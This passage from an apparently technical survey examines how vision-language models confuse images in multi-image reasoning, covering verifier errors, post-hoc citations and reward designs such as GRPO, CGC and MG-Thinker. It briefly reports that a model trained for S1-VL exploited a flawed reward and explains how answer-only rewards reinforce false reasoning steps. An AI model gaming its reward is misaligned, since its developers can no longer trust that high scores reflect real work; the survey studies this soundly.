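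Splitting a sentence into claims can also easily lose its presuppositions. The splitting prompt in *IntroConformal* (2026) requires one fact per claim, no pronouns, and no added inferences. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) similarly rules out implications that the text doesn't state. These limits on inference stop a splitter from making up claims, but under either of them, "the kettle in Photo 3 is smaller" might never yield the claim that Photo 3 has a kettle, which the check for invented comparisons depends on.

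Chance matches, described earlier for miscounted mugs, become more common in larger sets. If each other photo independently has a 10% chance of fitting a false claim, a plain misreading will look like a swap 19% of the time in a set of three photos (1 − 0.9²) and 61% of the time in a set of ten (1 − 0.9⁹).

### Relations that no single image shows

"There are six mugs in total" isn't true of any one photo, so testing it on each photo would wrongly mark it as a perception error. The grader has to check the three counts against their photos and then check the addition. *VERDICT* (2026), which checks reasoning about one image, similarly uses one verifier to compare a step with the image and another to judge only whether the step follows from the question and the earlier steps.

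Claims about identity can't be divided this way, because checking them requires looking at both images together, and a model may then confuse the two. Changes in viewpoint also cause errors. In *Breaking Déjà Vu* (2026), models judged whether two images showed the same place. Gemini and GPT-4.1 typically rejected true matches because the images showed different numbers of railway tracks or poles.

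Such differences are normal in photos of one place. In *From Scenes to Elements*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) labelled the visible features in 1,422 photos of 71 landmarks and found that the average photo showed only 34% of its landmark's listed features. A kettle missing from Photo 1 is therefore weak evidence that Photos 1 and 2 show different kitchens. A verifier needs a third answer for claims that the image neither confirms nor contradicts. *Atomic Visual Entailment* provides one with its "neutral" label, alongside "entailment" and "contradiction".

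### Errors by the verifier

The check described so far assumes a verifier that reads each image correctly. As described earlier, judges often missed planted errors, and they also make mistakes on much simpler questions. In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a model looked for four targets in 256 images from robot cameras. It never reported a target that wasn't there, but it missed 21 of the 63 that were visible. It found the orange traffic cone every time and missed the red stool in 62.5% of the images that showed it.

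Misses like these can make a correct claim look like a swap. For example, both photos might have a kettle when the claim is "Photo 1 has a kettle." If a verifier misses a third of visible objects, independently in each photo, it will reject the claim for Photo 1 and accept it for Photo 2 in 22% of such cases (1/3 × 2/3).

Other verifiers accept claims they should reject. In an example from *SAGE* (2026), the model gave a probability of 0.986 that a sign reading "Moorgreen Hospital" identified Stobhill Hospital. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports that models often describe an essential part of an object as visible after an editor has removed it. A verifier with that tendency might report a kettle in Photo 3 because the claim mentions one, and so accept an invented comparison.

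Adding a second verifier helps less if both make the same mistakes. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents six examples in which three separately trained models confidently gave the same wrong answer while largely ignoring the image. The researchers selected these examples, so they show that shared errors occur but not how often. It is safer to measure the verifier's misses and false alarms on photos with known contents, and to have people review the cases where its answers determine how an error is classified.

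### Citations added after the fact

A claim can pass every check against the image it names even though the model never used that image. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) draws this distinction for text. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from memory and then cite a document that agrees, so the citation is correct even though the document did not guide the answer.

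Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily such citations move. They had a Qwen2.5-7B model answer questions from five text passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence into a passage the model hadn't cited for it, left the original source in place and ran the model again. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of the sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on web pages.

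The planted words caused these changes. Without them, the input is identical to the original, and the model cites the original passage again. For images, an equivalent test might add a caption with the words "blue kettle" to Photo 1 and check whether the model starts to cite Photo 1 for the kettle in Photo 2.

Asking a model for citations after it has finished its answer can make the citations worse on questions that require reasoning. Wan and colleagues found that this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's citation score from 41.8 to 36.9 on such questions, although it raised the score from 51.7 to 65.2 on videos where the questions mostly involve recognising things. The models tended to attach abstract reasoning steps to arbitrary moments in the video. Some models that can't process sound cited the audio track in up to 31.6% of their citations.

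Editing an image, as in the object-replacement test described earlier, gives better evidence of whether the image guided a step. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) applies this idea to explanations by editing the visual feature that a model's explanation names and checking whether the model's new response is consistent with the edit. With several photos, the researcher could also edit the ones the step doesn't name. If the claim changes only when one of those photos is edited, the model probably drew on the wrong photo.

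## Training models to tie each step to an image

Checking a finished chain can reveal a wrong reference, but it doesn't stop the model from repeating the mistake. FOCUS and PulseFocus intervene while a trained model runs, whereas training changes the model itself. Developers often train in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example chains. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own chains, a reward function scores them, and an update makes high-scoring chains more likely.

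### Why a reward for the answer also rewards the swap

A widely used form of reinforcement learning is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several chains for the same question, and each chain i gets a reward Rᵢ, often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

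A positive advantage makes the tokens in a chain more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Every token in the chain gets the same advantage. *NAS-PO* (2026) points out that this gives the model no guidance on where to look.

Suppose the question about the kettle photos is "How many mugs are there in total?" and the model writes four chains:

| Chain | Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
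|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Six | 1 | +1 |
| Swaps the mug counts of Photos 1 and 2 | Six | 1 | +1 |
| Counts correctly but adds wrongly | Seven | 0 | −1 |
| Misses one mug in Photo 1 | Five | 0 | −1 |

The false statement "Photo 1 has three mugs" appears only in the second chain, so training makes it more likely. The true statement "Photo 2 has three mugs" appears in the other three, where it gets +1 once and −1 twice, so training on this group favours the false statement over the true one.

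Over many groups, the effect should even out. A swap doesn't change the total, so swapped chains get the same average reward as correct ones, and training doesn't favor either. If the group contained only the first two chains, both advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from it. "Which photo has the most mugs?" is a better training question, because the swapped chain gives the wrong answer and gets a negative advantage. Even then, the penalty also applies to the chain's true statements, such as "Photo 3 has one mug".

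Some recent multi-image training still rewards only the answer and its format. *Rethinking Multi-Image Re-Representation in Multi-Image Understanding* (2026) trains Qwen3-VL-8B with one point for each. *Genesis* (2026) also scores the reasoning steps for logical validity, completeness and consistency, but a chain that swaps two photos throughout can still be consistent. Checking claims against the picture, as in premise verification, gives a more relevant step reward. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) uses a vision-language model to check each sentence about visual content in a chain against the picture.

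Another approach is to train the model to state which image it is using. Four papers on such methods report higher accuracy, but none of them counts wrong-image references in the trained model's chains, and higher accuracy alone doesn't show that these errors became less frequent. In the earlier worked example, cutting the share of chains with a reference error from 30% to 10% raised accuracy from 81% to 87%. But better counting and adding could produce the same gain with the share still at 30%. Accuracy would reach 87% if the model answered correctly after 94% of chains without a reference error and 70% of chains with one.

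### Sub-questions about selected images

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Weaving Context Across Images*, train models to write "focus-centric visual chains". At each step, the model writes a sub-question, selects the images it needs, answers the sub-question and decides whether to continue. For the kettle photos, the model might write the sub-question "Does Photo 1 or Photo 2 have more mugs?" and select those two photos.

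The researchers started with images to build their 150,000 training examples. LLaVA-OneVision-7B described each image separately, and a text model used the descriptions to find related pairs. LLaVA-OneVision then looked at both images in each pair and described how they were related in time, space or meaning. The text model wrote a sub-question for each pair and combined the sub-questions into one larger question. This procedure records which images each sub-question is about, so no model has to work that out afterwards. The descriptions can still be wrong, since a small model that sees two images together may mix them up.

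Three PhD students checked 200 training examples for the right choice of images, correct sub-questions and a correct final answer. At least two of them approved all three in 97.5% of the examples. This directly tests image selection in the training data, but not in the trained models' output.

Training used only supervised fine-tuning. Across seven benchmarks, average accuracy rose by 3.16 percentage points for LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 2.24 for Qwen2-VL-7B. The largest gains were on MuirBench, where LLaVA-OneVision rose from 41.77% to 49.62% and Qwen2-VL from 39.12% to 44.50%. Qwen2-VL's score on Mantis-Eval fell by the equivalent of one question.

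The follow-up experiments cover the amount of data, the type of task, the number of images, data quality and performance on single images. None compares focus-centric chains with ordinary training on the same images, so some or all of the gain could come from extra training on multi-image questions.

### Matching regions and remembering images

*CMMCoT*, by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, was first released in 2025 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. It trains a model to write the coordinates of a box around each important object, followed by the index of the image that contains it. The system then crops that region from the image and feeds it back to the model. If the index is wrong, the model receives part of the wrong image.

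The paper's illustration could cause confusion because its text numbers the images from one, while the index starts at zero. "Image 1" therefore has index 0, and "image 3" has index 2. A model that mixes up the two conventions would retrieve the neighbouring image.

The training set has 260,000 examples. For the harder tasks, GPT-4o wrote reasoning chains, and those with the right answer were kept. If the answer was wrong, GPT-4o was given the correct one and tried again. This filter keeps any chain that mixes up images but still reaches the right answer.

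A later stage may create entity merges. If an object has boxes in several images, the researchers combine them into one box that covers them all. Suppose coordinates run from 0 to 1,000, and a kettle's box extends from (100, 400) to (200, 500) in Photo 1 and from (700, 300) to (850, 450) in Photo 2. The combined box extends from (100, 300) to (850, 500), which is 15 times the area of the kettle's box in Photo 1, and it doesn't mark the kettle properly in either photo. The paper doesn't report how many examples this affects.

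CMMCoT also has a memory, which it uses only when answering questions. The memory stores the vectors that the model computes for all the input images. When the model retrieves a region, it can add related information from these vectors to the region's tokens. This could help with comparisons, but unlike PulseFocus, it encourages the exchange of information between images, so it might also bring in details from the wrong image.

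The researchers added the parts one at a time to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 73.2% |
| With boxes and image indices | 73.3% |
| With the retrieved regions as well | 74.4% |
| With the memory as well | 74.6% |

Naming an image and a region made almost no difference unless the model also saw the region. The benchmarks score only answers, so they don't show how often the model retrieved a region from the wrong image.

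### Recording evidence image by image

*VisRAG2.0* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for answering questions about document pages that a search system has retrieved. The model first observes all the pages, then writes a numbered evidence record with one entry per page. If a page doesn't help, the model must write "no relevant information" in its entry. The model reasons and answers only after completing this record.

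Qwen2.5-VL-72B generated the example chains for questions about charts and infographics. According to the main text, the researchers kept a chain only if its answer was correct and its evidence came from exactly the pages known to be relevant. This filter is stricter than CMMCoT's, but it could still miss a swap between two relevant pages. The final set had 60,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 4,000 for reinforcement learning.

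The reward also depends on the evidence record. The model earns one point for each irrelevant page that it records as having no relevant information. For each relevant page, it earns k points multiplied by an F1 score for how closely its entry matches a reference entry from the larger model. The perception reward is the number of points earned divided by the number available.

For the question "Do the two kettles differ in colour?", the reference record might be "red kettle" for Photo 1, "blue kettle" for Photo 2 and "no relevant information" for Photo 3. Suppose k is 2 and F1 counts shared words. A correct record then earns 5 out of 5 points, for a reward of 1. If the model swaps the kettles, its answer is still "yes", but each kettle entry matches only one of two words, so the reward falls to (2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.6.

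The penalty for a swap shrinks as the entries become longer and more alike. "A kitchen with a red kettle and two mugs" shares seven of its nine words with "a kitchen with a blue kettle and three mugs", so a swap would still score 0.82. The reference entries can also contain the larger model's mistakes.

Sun and colleagues apply this reward only to the words in the observations and evidence record. The answer reward applies to the reasoning and the answer, and a format reward applies to everything. If a group contained only the correct and swapped records, with the same correct answer and format, the words in the correct record would get an advantage of +1 and those in the swapped record −1. The reasoning and answer would get zero in both. This partly solves the credit problem, but the reward doesn't check image numbers in the reasoning itself, so a model could record the kettles correctly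 and then swap them in its reasoning.

The ablation supports this targeted approach. The figures are averages over five document benchmarks and five training runs:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chain, reward for the answer | 67.1% ± 1.6 |
| Evidence record, reward for the answer | 69.9% ± 1.9 |
| Evidence record, all rewards applied to every token | 70.9% ± 2.0 |
| Evidence record, each reward applied to its own part | 74.9% ± 0.8 |

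Adding the perception reward to the whole chain improved accuracy by one point, which is less than the variation between runs. Restricting each reward to its own part of the chain added four points. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 54.2%.

The format can also help without training. Asking InternVL3-8B to record evidence by image raised its average accuracy from 57.7% to 60.5%, although its accuracy on infographics fell by about four points.

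Sun and colleagues also found that their model directed a larger share of its attention to human-marked evidence than the comparison models did. That is closer to a measure of image use, but it doesn't show whether the written entries refer to the right pages. The test datasets list the pages that contain each answer, so comparing those lists with the model's evidence records would give a rate of wrong-page references. The paper doesn't report this rate.

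### Five actions for reasoning about several images

*Mimic Human Cognition, Master Multi-Image Reasoning* (Yin, Li and colleagues, January 2026) presents a framework that divides a reasoning chain into five "meta-actions". In "Global", the model describes how the images relate, usually by number, and in "Focus" it examines the most important details. It notes points that are easy to confuse in "Hint", draws inferences in "Think" and gives the result in "Answer". The model can vary the order, as long as it ends with the answer.

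A small model first attempted each training question. GPT-4o then reasoned through the question again, using the same sequence of actions. If GPT-4o answered correctly, the researchers looked for a second correct reasoning chain with a different sequence of actions. They used about 56,000 questions with two chains each for supervised fine-tuning, and about 58,000 questions that GPT-4o got wrong for reinforcement learning.

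The reward covers the answer and the format. In the first stage, a correct chain also incurs a small penalty if other chains in the group, right or wrong, use the same sequence of actions. If the format is valid, a correct answer in this stage earns between 0.95 and 1, and a wrong one earns 0.5. A chain that describes the red kettle under "Focus" but assigns it to Photo 2 is not penalized for that mistake if its answer is right.

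After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 57.9% to 71.0% on MuirBench and from 48.3% to 55.7% on MIRB. The actions evidently require training, because simply prompting the original model to use them lowered its MuirBench score to 33.8%. The researchers also tested versions without one of the actions:

| Version | MuirBench | MIRB |
|---|---|---|
| All five actions | 71.0% | 55.7% |
| Without Global | 63.4% | 52.6% |
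| Without Focus | 61.6% | 53.2% |
| Without Hint | 63.5% | 52.3% |
| Without Think | 60.1% | 53.6% |

Removing "Think" lowered accuracy most on MuirBench, while removing "Hint" lowered it most on MIRB. The loss of "Focus" doesn't stand out, though one would expect it to if better image selection were the main reason for the gains. Accuracy is the only measure reported for these benchmarks, so the results can't show whether the model confuses images less often.

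### Rewards for choosing the right image

Several methods from 2026 directly reward models for choosing the right image. They mostly train models to locate objects in a set of images, because existing annotations make the right image and position easy to check. *GeM-VG* (2026), for example, gives a separate reward for identifying which images contain the target objects, even if the model locates them badly.

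*CGC* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a reasoning chain and then a list of objects, each with an image index, a label and a box. The researchers made about 36,000 training examples from existing single-image annotations. Half combine unrelated images in random order, and the other half combine an image with different crops of itself. In both cases, the correct image indices are known from how the example was built.

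The reward compares predicted and correct boxes only if they have the same image index. It uses intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the target is the blue kettle in Photo 2, a perfect box there earns one point, and correct formatting earns another. The same box with Photo 1's index earns only the format point. If the model also boxes the red kettle, the total drops from 2 to 1.5, so it can't get full credit by marking every kettle.

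Zheng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B without the image index, which gives the most direct evidence of its value:

| Benchmark | Original model | Trained without the index | Trained with the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG-Bench | 43.66 | 62.61 | 67.57 |
| VLM2-Bench | 66.76 | 68.72 | 73.81 |
| MuirBench | 63.54 | 64.27 | 66.42 |
| BLINK | 68.33 | 69.17 | 70.02 |

Without the index, about four-fifths of the improvement remained on MIG-Bench, which tests locating objects across images, but only about a quarter remained on VLM2-Bench and MuirBench. The index therefore seems to help most with matching and general multi-image questions, which don't require bounding boxes. A plausible explanation is that the index reduces wrong references, but these scores can't confirm this, and the results table gives no margins of error.

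*MG-Thinker* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the model one point for the right image index and, only if the index is right, up to one more for the position of the box. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 67.95% on MIG-Bench after a first round of supervised fine-tuning, 71.23% after training on reasoning chains and 76.71% after reinforcement learning. The main ablations compare training stages and algorithms, so they don't isolate the effect of the image reward.

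The higher score also doesn't prove that this method beats CGC. The untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 43.66% on MIG-Bench in one paper and 32.90% in the other, so the two papers must have used different test conditions.

### Naming the right image without using it

Both CGC and MG-Thinker score the list of objects after the reasoning chain, not the chain itself. Suppose the model reasons that "Photo 1 has a blue kettle and three mugs" but then lists the blue kettle under Photo 2 with an accurate box. It still earns the full reward. If that reward is above the group's average, GRPO also reinforces the false sentence about Photo 1, just as rewarding only correct answers can reinforce faulty reasoning.

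Huang and colleagues partly address this by filtering their example chains. They discard chains that state the conclusion at the start, and keep the rest only if they correct a wrong box or improve the overlap by a set amount. Passing this filter shows that the text helped the model find the object, but not that every image reference in the text was right. The filter also doesn't apply to the chains the model writes during reinforcement learning.

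A model may also choose the right image without fully checking its contents. With three photos, a random guess is right a third of the time. Shuffling the images, as Zheng and colleagues do, stops the model from relying on one position. But if the other images are unrelated, "the blue kettle" may be the only kettle in the set, and the model doesn't have to check its colour. Photos of two similar kitchens, each with a kettle of a different colour, would make a better test.

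An accurate box is much harder to guess than an image number, so it is good evidence that the model used Photo 2 to locate the kettle. The model could still take the number of mugs beside the kettle from Photo 1. *RefCaptioner* (2026) ties the check more closely to individual statements. It rewards correct references to source images within video captions and limits the reward if the model invents a reference.

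Another option is to have the image's name trigger an action, as CMMCoT does. In *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model must give an image index to enlarge part of an image or look at the whole image again. This guarantees that the model receives the image it names, but its next statement may not depend on that image. *S1-VL* (2026) rewards the model if its last crop contains enough information to answer the question, but this reward has the same limitation. The developers of S1-VL also found that the model exploited a badly designed version of the reward during training.

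Rewarding attention wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. *RECAP* (2026) measures how much each written token attends to visual tokens, but adds up the attention over all of them, so a model given several photos would get the same score for looking at the wrong one. The per-image measure that Li used would separate the two cases, but a model can attend to the right image and still accept a false claim about it.

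A stricter reward could use the image-editing test from the previous section to check whether a claim depends on the photo it names. None of the rewards described here includes this test. It would require edited images and at least two extra runs per claim, one with the named photo edited and one with another photo edited.
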